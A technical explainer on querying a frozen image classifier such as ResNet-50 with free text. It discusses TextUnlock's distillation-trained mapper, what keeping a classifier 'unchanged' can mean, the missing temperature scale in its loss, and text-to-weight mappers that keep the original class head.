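# Querying a Fixed Image Classifier with Free Text Without Changing Its Predictions

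## The task and what "unchanged" can mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, called a class. In a closed-set classifier, the developers fix the list of classes before training, and the trained model's only output for an image is one score for each class on that list. If the list contains "tiger" and "zebra" but not "striped", every image gets a score for the two animals but none for "striped", even though stripes are much of what distinguishes a tiger from a lion or a zebra from a horse.

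Researchers have built several methods for querying a trained classifier with free text. A user types a word or a sentence, and the method returns a text score, a number for how well the words fit the image as the classifier's network has processed it. The classifier's weights, the numbers set by training, stay frozen. Researchers often claim that the classifier's behaviour stays the same too, which can mean several things.

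### From an image to class probabilities

The running example is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 images for measuring accuracy. The software library PyTorch distributes a trained copy. According to the library's *resnet50* documentation page, this copy has 25,557,032 parameters, its class list begins with tench, goldfish and great white shark, and its highest-scoring class is the right one for 76.13% of the test images.

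The software resizes the photograph and cuts out a square of 224 by 224 pixels. The network's layers turn that square into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with 2,048 numbers at each position. The network then averages each of the 2,048 numbers over the 49 positions. This gives a single vector of 2,048 numbers, called the features and written f. The network's decision depends on the image only through f.

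The last layer, the class head W, holds 2,048 weights for each of the 1,000 classes. To score "tiger", it multiplies each feature by the corresponding tiger weight and adds up the products (most implementations also add a constant per class, which the notation usually leaves out). The 1,000 sums are the logits, or raw class scores. The head is the simplest part of the network and holds about 8% of its parameters (2,048 × 1,000 weights; own arithmetic). The difference between the tiger and zebra logits is also a weighted sum of the features, where each weight is the tiger weight minus the zebra weight.

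Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. Writing z for the logits and K for the number of classes, the probability of class i is

$$o_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image logits of 4 for tiger, 2 for zebra and 0 for goldfish. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (rounded). The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would not change them. The full set of class probabilities for an image is the original distribution, o. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) write the whole last stage as o = softmax(f · W) in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*.

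The probabilities over the list always sum to one, whatever the image shows. Sammani and colleagues point out that "person" is not an ImageNet category. Given a passport photograph, the classifier therefore spreads the probability over dogs, fish, clothing and furniture, and it has no output to indicate that none of them fits.

### Comparing images with words

A text encoder is a model that turns a word or sentence into a vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Sammani and colleagues use a small one, all-MiniLM-L12-v1, which was trained on more than a billion pairs of texts and produces vectors of 384 numbers. They suggest that the vectors for "freshwater", "fins" and "orange" might be near the vector for "goldfish".

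The usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors with opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the length of either vector does not change their cosine similarity.

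Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used this measure to train an image encoder and a text encoder together, and called the result CLIP. They trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step, they took 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and to lower it for every mismatched pairing. After training, a photograph of a tiger and the sentence "a photo of a tiger" have nearby vectors in a shared space.

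CLIP can then classify images into classes it was not trained on. The user writes a prompt for each class, by default "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the picture. The program computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each prompt, multiplies it by a fixed number, the temperature scale, and applies softmax. The scaling matters because the similarities differ so little. For two classes at 0.30 and 0.25, softmax alone gives 51% and 49%, while a scale of 100, the largest that Radford and colleagues allowed in training, gives 99.3% and 0.7% (own arithmetic).

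The prompt helps because a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one "crane" class for the machine and another for the bird, and a text encoder given only the word "crane" cannot distinguish them. The default prompt raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%, partly because most texts in CLIP's training data were full sentences.

Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a generator of weights for a linear classifier, and much of the later work depends on this observation. The K prompt vectors, stacked as rows, form the matrix of class-name embeddings U, which does the same job in CLIP as the class head W does in ResNet-50. Each matrix has one row of weights per class, and each class score is a sum of products. The weights in W are learned from labelled images, so a new class needs new training, whereas those in U come from text, so adding "striped" to the list takes one more pass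 through the text encoder. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022) uses the term "open-vocabulary models" for systems that can add classes from text in this way.

ResNet-50's features cannot be compared with text vectors in the same way. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, while the text encoder produces 384 numbers. Padding or trimming them to the same length would not help, because no step in training made the seventh feature correspond to the seventh number of a text vector. *F-VLM* (2022), which describes a system for finding and naming objects in images, stresses that the text encoder must be the one trained together with the image encoder. ResNet-50 has no such text encoder, so vectors have to be converted from one space into the other. Most of the methods do this with a mapper, a small network trained for the purpose while everything else stays frozen.

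### Why not retrain the classifier, or use CLIP instead

An engineer who wants text queries could train ResNet-50 further on images with captions. The result would accept text, but it would be a different model. Sammani and colleagues object that retraining alters the decision process that someone wanted to examine. Training choices can make a large difference even when the architecture stays the same. PyTorch offers two sets of ResNet-50 weights with the same classes and number of parameters, but one reaches 76.13% accuracy and the other, from a newer training recipe, reaches 80.858%. An explanation of why the newer weights classify an image as a tiger does not apply to the older ones.

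Using CLIP in place of the classifier fails for the same reason. The failure is less obvious because CLIP's 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet matches that of the original ResNet-50. But Radford and colleagues report that CLIP loses much less accuracy than equally accurate ImageNet classifiers when the images change in character, so the two models do not decide in the same way. A high similarity between "striped" and a photograph in CLIP's space therefore shows how CLIP represents the photograph, not how the classifier does.

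The problem can return even when the original classifier stays in place. Sammani and colleagues argue that a method which gets its concept scores from CLIP interprets the classifier through CLIP's measure of similarity, and that this is "not fundamentally different from replacing the legacy model". They add that the method can inherit CLIP's biases, such as its tendency to be misled by writing in the image. The argument seems strong against methods that never use the classifier's features, but weaker against those that start from these features and take only the text space from CLIP, where one can test how much CLIP contributes.

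The reason to use text queries is that a word can name the evidence behind a class score, whereas a heatmap, the common alternative, only marks the image regions that affected the score most. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) give the example of "snake body" and "scaly texture", which occupy nearly the same pixels. Covering the region removes both, so it does not reveal which one affected the score. Cues that are relations between parts of an image are even harder to mark as a region. Whether words help people understand a classifier better is a separate, empirical question.

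### Three levels of "unchanged"

Suppose someone has given ResNet-50 a text interface and reports that the classifier is unchanged. "Unchanged" could mean any of the following, each stricter than the one before.

1. Same top class: for every image, the class with the highest score is the one it was before.
2. Same probabilities: for every image, all K class probabilities are what they were before.
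3. Same computation: the model gets from features to prediction by the same steps, using the same features with the same weights.

The first two correspond to a standard distinction. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, calls the class probabilities soft predictions and the top class the hard prediction. The soft predictions determine the hard one, so models with matching probabilities also have matching top classes, but models with the same top class can have different probabilities.

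The invented three-class example is enough to separate them. Let a second model produce logits exactly half as large as the first:

| Class | Original logit | Original probability | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 4 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Zebra | 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Goldfish | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.09 |

Both models rank the three classes in the same order, with tiger first. If halving is all the second model does, the two models will agree on the top class for every image. But suppose a user automatically accepts predictions above 80% and sends the rest to a person. The original model's tiger prediction would be accepted, while the new model's would be sent to a person. The model has changed for that user, even though a test that counted matching top classes would show perfect agreement.

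Two classifier heads can also give the same probabilities for different reasons. Suppose one feature is high when the image has stripes, another is high when it has orange fur, and the two have equal values in every test photograph. Two heads differ only in how they compute the tiger logit. One uses four times the stripe feature, and the other uses four times the fur feature. Their probabilities are identical on the test photographs, but for a white tiger, with stripes at 1 and orange fur at 0, the first head gives a tiger logit of 4 and the second gives 0. The question "Did stripes lead to this prediction?" has different answers for the two heads even on the test photographs, but comparing their probabilities there cannot reveal this.

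This example depends on images outside the test set, so a wider test might reveal the difference. But no comparison of outputs can distinguish two heads that give the same probabilities for every possible feature vector while computing different intermediate vectors. Sammani and colleagues define a classifier's reasoning process as how it maps visual features to class probabilities, so by their definition these two heads reason alike. The third level is stricter, which matters in practice because a text score is often read from an intermediate vector. If that vector exists only in the new head, the score describes a step that the original classifier never took.

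### A reader beside the head, or a new head

How much of this needs checking depends on where the text part sits. One arrangement leaves the class head in place and adds a text reader next to it. The features go to W, which produces the prediction as always, and a copy goes through a mapper into text space, where the program compares it with the user's query. FaithTrace, by Yamauchi and colleagues, has this form. It fits a linear map with a constant term from the classifier's features to CLIP's image vectors and uses the map only to produce explanations, "leaving inference and accuracy unchanged". That holds at all three levels and needs no experiment, since the path from image to prediction is the same as before.

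Keeping the head in place guarantees only that the predictions stay the same. A reader that returned random words would also meet this guarantee, so the evidence for a reader has to show that its text score is connected with what W does with the features. Yamauchi and colleagues raise this objection to earlier readers. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, two of those readers produced phrases such as "birdseed" and "feeding on ground", which suit many birds and do not explain why the classifier predicted brambling.

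The other arrangement replaces W with a text-based head. The mapper transforms the features, the program compares the mapped features with the class-name embeddings U, and the similarities are the new logits. *F-VLM* does something close to this in object detection, where text embeddings of the category names replace the last layer and the user can add categories afterwards. TextUnlock, the method of Sammani and colleagues, does it for ordinary classifiers by training the mapper to reproduce o. This arrangement is attractive because it scores classes such as "tiger" and free queries such as "striped" from the same mapped features, using the same operation.

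The drawback is that preservation has to be measured. With TextUnlock, ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.13% to 75.80%, a net loss of 165 correct answers on 50,000 images (own arithmetic). The average loss over the 40 classifiers that Sammani and colleagues converted is about 0.2 points. These losses are small, but accuracy alone can't show whether even the weakest of the three levels is met. Images that only the new head gets right offset images that only the old head got right, so the number of changed predictions for ResNet-50 could be much higher than 165.

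An operator can also keep W for predictions and use the text-based head only for queries. This again guarantees that the predictions don't change, but the text-based head only approximates the head that makes them, and how closely it does so must still be measured.

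## Training a text-based head to copy the classifier's own probabilities

How closely a text-based head approximates the original one depends on what its mapper learns from. TextUnlock trains the mapper to match the classifier's original distribution o for each training image, without using human labels. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis described the method in a 2025 preprint, *Unlocking Text Capabilities in Vision Models*. Sammani and colleagues published a revised version in 2026, under the name TextUnlock, in the Findings of CVPR, a computer vision conference.

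### The procedure

Besides the trained classifier, the method needs a ready-made text encoder, the list of class names and a set of images, which can be unlabelled. For ResNet-50 the steps are:

1. Freeze the image network, the class head W and the text encoder T. Only the mapper's weights will change.
2. Write the prompt "an image of a {class}" for each of the 1,000 class names and encode each prompt with T. Scale the resulting vectors to length 1 and stack them as the rows of U.
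3. Pass a training image through the image network to get its features f (2,048 numbers), then through W and softmax to get o.
4. Pass f through the mapper to get the mapped features, written f̃ (384 numbers), and scale them to length 1.
5. Take the dot product of f̃ with each row of U. Since all the vectors have length 1, these products are cosine similarities. They are the new logits, s.
6. Apply softmax to s, compare the result with o, and adjust the mapper's weights to bring the two closer.

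Steps 3 to 6 repeat over the whole training set. After training, the new head no longer needs W. It predicts the class whose prompt is most similar to f̃, and it scores a free query such as "striped" by the query's similarity to f̃. The mapper receives the same 2,048 numbers as W, so it cannot recover anything about the photograph that the frozen network has discarded.

### The loss

Write q for the probabilities that softmax produces from the similarities. The loss for one image is the cross-entropy between o and q:

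$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} o_i \log q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

In the three-class example, the original classifier gave tiger 0.87, zebra 0.12 and goldfish 0.02. Suppose an untrained mapper sends the photograph to a vector whose similarities with the three prompts are 1, 0 and −1. Softmax turns these into probabilities q of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is the average of −log q over the classes, weighted by the original probabilities o, and comes to 0.557 (own arithmetic, from unrounded probabilities).

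Sammani and colleagues remark that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from o to q, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of the divergence shows why:

$$D_{KL}(o \,\|\, q) = \sum_i o_i \log \frac{o_i}{q_i} = \sum_i o_i \log o_i - \sum_i o_i \log q_i = L - H(o)$$

H(o) is the entropy of the original distribution, which is small when the classifier is confident and large when it spreads its probability widely. It depends only on frozen parts, so training the mapper cannot change it, and any reduction in L reduces the divergence by the same amount. In the example, H(o) is 0.441, which leaves a divergence of 0.116. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Because the raw loss includes H(o), it is a poor guide to the quality of the copy. A loss of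 0.5 would mean a nearly perfect copy for this photograph but a bad one for a photograph on which the classifier is almost certain.

The derivative of the loss with respect to each similarity is q_i − o_i, a standard result for softmax with cross-entropy. In the example it is −0.20 for tiger, so a training step raises the tiger similarity. It is 0.13 for zebra and 0.07 for goldfish, so the step lowers both. The corrections stop only when every class's probability matches the classifier's. One photograph gives the mapper 1,000 targets, including small ones such as the 12% for zebra. Sammani and colleagues note that the loss thereby carries the classifier's relations between classes.

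They compare the training to knowledge distillation, in which a small student model is trained to reproduce the probabilities of a larger teacher. Here the student and teacher share the whole image network and differ only in the last stage.

### Why the targets are not the labels

The obvious alternative is to train the mapper on the correct class of each image. Sammani and colleagues reject this for two reasons, one of which is that it needs annotated data. That matters little for their own experiments, since ImageNet comes with labels, but it would matter for a company that no longer has the data its classifier was trained on.

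The more important reason is their general objection to retraining, that it would produce a different classifier. Suppose the photograph in the example shows a zebra, but the original classifier gives tiger 87%. Training on the label would push the mapped features towards "an image of a zebra", and the new head might learn to classify the photograph correctly. Someone who wanted to know why the original classifier predicted a tiger would then be querying a head that predicts a zebra. Training on o instead pushes the new head to give tiger 87% as well.

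Labels also contain no information about W. A mapper trained on them would use the frozen features but could weight them in any way that fit the labels. The original distribution o depends on W, so a mapper trained on o learns some of how W uses the features.

Sammani and colleagues' term "label-free" applies only to this last stage of training, because the classifier itself learned from labels. They trained each mapper on ImageNet's training set, which the classifiers had also been trained on. Classifiers are usually more confident, and more often right, on images from their own training, so o is probably closer to the labels there than on new photographs, and the mapper gets fewer examples of uncertain or wrong predictions. An operator could correct for this with unlabelled photographs from the classifier's everyday use, which would not be possible if the mapper were trained on labels.

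### The recipe

The text encoder is the MiniLM model from the earlier description of the task, with m = 384. The mapper for a classifier with n features has three layers, as Sammani and colleagues specify in their supplement:

- The first layer turns n numbers into 2n. Layer normalisation follows, which gives the numbers a standard mean and spread, then GELU, a smooth nonlinear function, and then dropout, which sets a random half of the numbers to zero at each training step to reduce overfitting.
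- The second layer turns 2n numbers into 2n, again with layer normalisation and GELU.
- The third layer turns 2n numbers into m and has nothing after it.

Sammani and colleagues train each mapper with the Adam optimiser on batches of 256 images. The learning rate starts at 0.0001 and falls along a cosine curve. The training images are randomly cropped and horizontally flipped, as they were when the classifiers were trained. Each mapper was trained on a single Nvidia GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. They do not give the number of passes through the training set, so the total computing time is unclear.

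The mapper, which they call lightweight, takes little compute to train but has many parameters. With ResNet-50's 2,048 features, its three layers hold about 26.8 million (own arithmetic), which is more than the 25.6 million in ResNet-50 itself and about 13 times as many as in the class head that the mapper and U replace. Training takes little compute because the image network only runs forwards, and because each mapper weight is used in one multiplication per image, while most of ResNet-50's weights are used in many, one for each position in the image.

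The new head's size affects what "unchanged" can mean. The original head maps features to logits in one linear step, while the new head first passes the features through two nonlinear layers. Even if their probabilities matched perfectly, the two heads would compute them differently.

The preprint also claims to use up to 400,000 times less text than CLIP-based methods. This figure compares CLIP's 400 million captions with the 1,000 class names used to train the mapper, and leaves out the billion text pairs used to train MiniLM.

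### How much the design choices matter

Mapper size has the largest effect among the choices Sammani and colleagues tested. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for ResNet-50, whose original head reaches 76.13%.

| Hidden layers in the mapper | Numbers per hidden layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 72.48% |
| 1 | 4,096 | 74.01% |
| 2 | 2,048 | 75.41% |
| 2 | 4,096 | 75.80% |

(The supplement's table labels the count only as "layers". The last row has the same accuracy as the three-layer recipe, so the count presumably leaves out the final layer.) The top and bottom rows differ by 1,660 correct answers on 50,000 images. Accuracy rises with both depth and width, and the best mapper is the largest in the table, so a larger one might do slightly better.

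Depth helps the mapper, even though the original logits are a linear function of the features, because text space is too small (own derivation). The new logits are products of f̃ with the rows of U, and f̃ has only 384 numbers, so the new head can vary its 1,000 logits in at most 384 independent ways. The original head starts from 2,048 features and can vary its logits in up to 1,000 independent ways. A linear mapper would have to use one compromise for all images. A nonlinear mapper has the same limit of 384, but it can give up accuracy on different classes for different images. For a photograph of a cat, for example, it can match the logits for cat classes precisely and those for truck classes only roughly. The limit also means that the new head generally can't copy the original exactly for every possible image, however long the training.

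The choice of text encoder hardly affects accuracy. With ResNet-50, DistilRoberta gives 75.73%, a question-answering version of MPNet 75.76%, the base MPNet 75.78% and MiniLM 75.80%, a range of 35 images out of 50,000. Sammani and colleagues trained a new mapper for each encoder, and a mapper can send tiger photographs to the "tiger" vector wherever that vector is, provided the class vectors are far enough apart. The similar accuracies don't establish their conclusion that even weaker encoders understand class names. For example, they list as a limitation that "drake" is a male duck in ImageNet but the encoder associates the word more with the musician. The mapper can still send duck photographs to that word's vector. Accuracy on the class list is therefore no reason to prefer one encoder over another for queries in new words.

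The test of prompt wording is more informative because the mapper stayed fixed. Sammani and colleagues took the converted ViT-B/16, a transformer network that processes an image as a grid of patches, and replaced U with vectors from differently worded prompts. Of the 19 wordings, the one used in training had the highest accuracy, at 80.70%. "A photo of many {}." gave 80.54%, "a photo of my {}." gave 80.45%, and "a jpeg-corrupted photo of a {}." gave the lowest, 80.34%. The mapper had never been trained with the other 18 sets of vectors, yet the worst of them gave only 180 fewer correct answers. New wording probably moves all 1,000 class vectors in roughly the same direction, which adds about the same amount to every logit and so doesn't change their order. Some change in the text vectors therefore has little effect on the new head's accuracy. But every prompt still contained the exact class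 name, so this is weak evidence about queries such as "striped".

Sammani and colleagues also checked that accuracy depends on the image features and the mapper's trained weights, using four converted classifiers that normally score between 81% and 87%. They replaced each image's features with the validation set's average features, or with random numbers of the same mean and spread, and in a separate test they randomised the mapper's weights. Accuracy fell to between 0.09% and 0.13%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. When they gave each image the features of another, randomly chosen image, accuracy was between 1.70% and 1.87%. They do not explain why this is above chance. It is about one fiftieth of each model's normal accuracy, as if one image in 50 had received features from its own class (own arithmetic). These checks rule out a mapper that ignores the image, but a mapper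 trained on labels would pass them too, so they do not measure how well the new head copies the old one.

### Why only class names go into the prompts

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so besides the class name, a prompt could say that a tiger is a cat and a cat is a mammal. It could also include a description of the class written by a language model. Sammani and colleagues avoid both, calling them "cheating". They argue that the classifier has learned its own hierarchy and distinguishing features, and that supplying others would force it to attend to features the experimenter chose. They add that the descriptions would leak into later uses of the method.

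The point about leakage seems right. If the training prompt were "an image of a tiger, a large cat with black stripes", the mapper would move tiger photographs towards a vector that partly represents stripes. A high score for "black stripes" would later look like a finding about the classifier, even though it came from the experimenter's prompt.

The other argument is weaker than it sounds. Descriptions would change U but not o, and the image network and W would stay frozen, so the mapper would still train to reproduce the same probabilities. Descriptions would, however, change where the mapper places photographs in text space, and therefore the answers to new queries, which is the leakage problem again. Leaving out descriptions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because MiniLM's own training may already have placed "tiger" near "stripes". A separate test is needed to measure how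 much of a new word's score comes from the encoder and how much from the classifier.

Bare names cause a practical problem when two classes share one. If the list calls both of ImageNet's crane classes "crane", they get the same prompt and the same row in U, so the new head gives both the same score for every image, and training cannot separate them (own derivation). Someone has to add a word, as in "crane bird" or "construction crane", and that word is already a very short description. The distinction between a name and a description is therefore less sharp than the argument implies, though one added word leaks much less than a sentence about plumage.

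The method also needs a reasonably long class list. Sammani and colleagues write that they could not convert a classifier trained on Waterbirds, which has only the classes "waterbird" and "landbird", because two labels are too few to learn meaningful text representations. The loss explains why (own derivation). With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two similarities, which is the dot product of f̃ and the difference between the two class vectors. Training therefore controls f̃ along only one direction in a 384-dimensional space. Its position in the other directions affects the answers to free queries, but the loss does not connect it to the classifier's output. With 1,000 classes there are 999 such differences, which can be enough to span the whole space.

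### The missing temperature scale

The printed loss of TextUnlock omits the temperature scale that CLIP applies to its similarities. The pseudocode that Sammani and colleagues published also omits it, scaling the vectors to length 1 and passing their dot products directly to softmax. With 1,000 classes, the omission has a very large effect. The calculations below are this report's own.

A class gets the highest possible probability when its own similarity is 1 and the other 999 are all −1:

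$$q_{\max} = \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 999\, e^{-1}} = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + 999} \approx 0.0073$$

So without a scale, no class can get more than about 0.73%, however certain the original classifier is. Reaching that cap would require the other 999 prompts to all point in exactly the opposite direction to the winning class's prompt, and real class names cannot come close to that. If the other prompts are at right angles to the winning one, the cap is 0.27%. In the three-class example, the cap is 79%, which is closer to but still below the 87% that the original classifier gave tiger.

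A scale removes the cap. Let t be the scale and d the gap between the top similarity and the others, which for simplicity are all equal. The top probability p, and the scale needed to reach it, are

$$p = \frac{e^{t d}}{e^{t d} + K - 1}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{d} \log \frac{p\,(K-1)}{1-p}$$

For a top probability of 0.9 among 1,000 classes, the logarithm is about 9.1, which is the gap needed between the top logit and the rest. If the cosine similarities differ by 0.3, the scale has to be about 30. The table shows how strongly the top probability depends on the scale.

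| Scale | Top probability, cosine gap 0.1 | Top probability, cosine gap 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 0.27% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 2.0% | 89% |
| 100 | 96% | over 99.99% |

Sammani and colleagues appear not to have released code for TextUnlock, so it is unclear whether their implementation multiplies the similarities by a scale factor. Papers often leave out such details, and this one may have too. Their accuracy figures don't show whether they used one, because multiplying all similarities by the same positive number never changes which is highest.

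If they trained exactly as printed, the new head can still pick the right class. When all the similarities are close together, the loss is approximately

$$L \approx \log K - \tilde{f} \cdot \Big( \sum_i o_i u_i - \bar{u} \Big)$$

where u_i is the vector for class i and ū is the plain average of all the class vectors. Training then turns f̃ towards the average of the class vectors weighted by the classifier's probabilities, minus ū. For a photograph that the classifier confidently calls a tiger, this is close to the tiger vector minus the average, and "tiger" will normally have the highest similarity. Uncertain images are riskier. If the classifier divides its probability between "tiger" and "tabby", the weighted average falls between the two, and "tiger cat", another ImageNet class, could come out on top even though the classifier gave it very little. One would therefore expect an unscaled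 head to change predictions mainly where the original classifier was undecided.

The head might come close to matching the classifier's top class, but its probabilities would be nothing like the original ones. A user who automatically accepts predictions above 80% would no longer accept any, and the claim that the method preserves the classifier's distribution would be wrong.

Applying a scale after training would fix only part of this. It could correct the average top probability without changing any prediction. But in the approximation above, similarities follow the probabilities, whereas an exact copy needs them to follow the logarithms of the probabilities. For example, if two unlikely classes have original probabilities of 1% and 0.01%, their original logits differ by 4.6, but their weights in the average differ by less than 0.01, so training the unscaled head does little to separate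 them. A single scale that corrects the top probability will generally leave the difference between such classes wrong.

If the implementation did have a scale inside the softmax during training, the loss can work as described, and matching the classifier's probabilities is a realistic aim within the limit of 384 dimensions. The training recipe should then include the value of the scale, or the rule for learning it, along with the learning rate. Anyone reimplementing the method should include a scale, and can detect its absence from the loss curve. On a 1,000-class problem without a scale, no probability can exceed 0.73%, so the loss can never fall below 4.91. A head that gave every class the same probability would have a loss of 6.91, and a working copy of a confident classifier should end up far below both values.

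## Mapping text into the classifier's weights and keeping the original head

TextUnlock maps image features into text space and replaces the class head. A mapper can instead carry text into feature space, so the class head can stay in place.

### A new column for any text

In the notation f · W, the class head W has one column of 2,048 weights for each class. The tiger column has as many entries as the feature vector, and a photograph tends to get a high tiger logit when its features point in a similar direction to this column. W therefore pairs 1,000 texts, the class names, with vectors in feature space. In *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2025) train a mapper on these pairs so that it can produce a column for any other text. The classifier and the text encoder T stay frozen.

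1. Write the prompt "an image of a {class}" for each class name and encode it with T.
2. Pass each text vector through the mapper, which returns a predicted column ŵ of 2,048 numbers.
3. Compare each predicted column with the true column w, and adjust the mapper to bring their directions closer.
4. After training, pass a new text such as "striped" through T and the mapper. The cosine similarity between the resulting column and a photograph's features f is the text score.

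The loss in step 3 adds up the differences in direction over the K classes:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(1 - \cos(\hat{w}_i, w_i)\big)$$

It is zero when every predicted column points in exactly the right direction, whatever its length. The original head does depend on length, because a logit is a dot product, usually plus a constant. Suppose two columns have lengths 2 and 1, and cosine similarities of 0.5 and 0.8 with f. The first has the lower cosine similarity but gets the higher logit, since 2 × 0.5 is more than 1 × 0.8. Sammani and Deligiannis describe the classifier as choosing the class with the highest cosine similarity, which is only approximately true. The text score for "striped" is therefore not on the same scale as the tiger logit.

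The predictions stay the same at all three levels if W continues to make them, as with any text reader placed beside the head. However, the new column must stay out of the softmax. In the three-class example with logits of 4, 2 and 0, adding a "striped" column with a logit of 4 would reduce the tiger probability from 87% to 46% (own arithmetic).

The method preserves the classifier's distribution because it keeps the original weights W. Sammani and Deligiannis write that it does so "by learning to regress the weights W", but when they replaced all the columns of ResNet-50's W with predicted ones, accuracy fell from 76.13% to 63.42%. The lower accuracy is what would be expected from a mapper trained on only 900 of the classes (own arithmetic), so a mapper trained on all 1,000 would probably do better.

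### From recognising new classes to explaining predictions

Researchers first predicted a classifier's weights from text to recognise new classes. In *Write a Classifier*, Elhoseiny, Elgammal and Saleh (2016) wanted to recognise bird and flower species for which they had an encyclopedia article but no photographs. They considered a regression from articles to weights, trained on the known species, but expected it to work poorly on its own because there are far fewer known species than weights in a classifier, and predictions become unreliable for texts unlike the training texts. Their final method therefore also learns from photographs of the known species, and it pushes the new species' classifier to reject all of them.

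According to *A Multi-class Approach* (2020), Ba and colleagues used deep neural networks to predict the classifier's weights. *Image-free Classifier Injection for Zero-Shot Classification* (Christensen, Mancini and colleagues, 2023) then removed the need for images with a method called ICIS. It learns only from class descriptions and the head's existing weight columns, and adds the new columns to the head. Sammani and Deligiannis built on this idea and used ICIS as their baseline.

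Explanation has different requirements from recognition (own argument). A recogniser's column for a new bird species should give low scores to photographs of known species, but a column for "striped" should give high scores to photographs of known classes such as tigers and zebras. A recogniser's new columns can also outscore the old ones, which lowers accuracy on known classes. In one test by Christensen and colleagues, the classifier recognised 87.6% of photographs of 150 known bird species when the new columns were never allowed to score highest. With the ICIS columns it recognised 45.8% of photographs of 50 new species, but accuracy on the known ones fell to 73.7%. An explanation avoids this loss because its columns never enter the head. However, labelled photographs can show whether a recogniser works, while no such labels exist for the words that explain a prediction.

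### Training on 1,000 pairs

Training takes about 10 seconds on one graphics card because no photographs pass through the image network and all 1,000 pairs fit into a single batch. The whole run is 2,500 updates to the mapper, a small two-layer network. With ResNet-50 and the text encoder MPNet, which outputs 768 numbers, the mapper has about 4.3 million weights, while the 1,000 true columns contain only about 2 million numbers (own arithmetic). The mapper could therefore memorise the columns without learning anything that carries over to new words.

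Sammani and Deligiannis use two main techniques against this, besides ordinary dropout inside the mapper. Input dropout sometimes sets half of the text vector to zero during training, so the mapper sees varied versions of each prompt. The second technique, which they call soft dropout, is a learned gate that multiplies each output number by a value between 0 and 1. They tested both by training the mapper on 900 ImageNet classes and predicting columns for the other 100. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs of those 100 classes, with all 1,000 predicted columns as candidates.

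| Training set-up | Correct class ranked first | Correct class in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-error loss | 3.12% | 35.56% |
| Cosine loss | 5.86% | 40.64% |
| Cosine loss, input dropout | 17.24% | 54.38% |
| Cosine loss, input dropout, soft dropout | 33.28% | 66.20% |

The two techniques make a large difference here, but only 20 of the 38 classifiers use soft dropout, because it slightly reduced accuracy for the others. Accuracy also depends on the text encoder, at 33.28% with MPNet, 26.94% with MiniLM, and 24.16% with the weakest of the four. The encoder hardly affected accuracy with TextUnlock, but there the mapper had trained on every class in the test. Prompt wording also has more effect than it did with TextUnlock. Changing "an image of a {class}" to "a black and white image of the {class}" lowers accuracy on the new classes to 30.14%.

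ICIS reaches only 13.04% on the same test, but it does better on the 900 training classes, at 74.18% against 66.77% for the newer method. Over all 1,000 classes, ICIS gets 68.1% and the newer method 63.4% (own arithmetic). When only the 100 new columns are scored, the two methods are almost equal, at 49.80% for ICIS and 50.88% for the newer method. The newer method's advantage for ResNet-50 therefore seems to come mostly from new columns outscoring old ones more often, and much less from telling new classes apart.

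Results vary widely across the 38 classifiers, which include convolutional networks and transformers. The newer ResNet-50 weights reach 11.66% on the new classes, while the transformer ViT-B/32 reaches only 2.66%. When only the 100 new columns are scored, they reach 44.24% and 33.46%. Many predicted columns evidently point in a useful direction but score lower than the column of a class the mapper was trained on. Explanations that compare the score of a new phrase with that of a class name are therefore risky. Comparing two new phrases is probably safer.

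### How far a new word can be from the class names

The test with 100 new classes is fairly easy. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, so a new breed has many close relatives among the training pairs. The classifiers had also trained on photographs of all 1,000 classes, so their features already separated the 100 classes that were new to the mapper. A word such as "striped" has neither advantage. The training pairs also link only the names of whole classes to columns that detect them, so the mapper never sees a property paired with a column that detects it (own argument).

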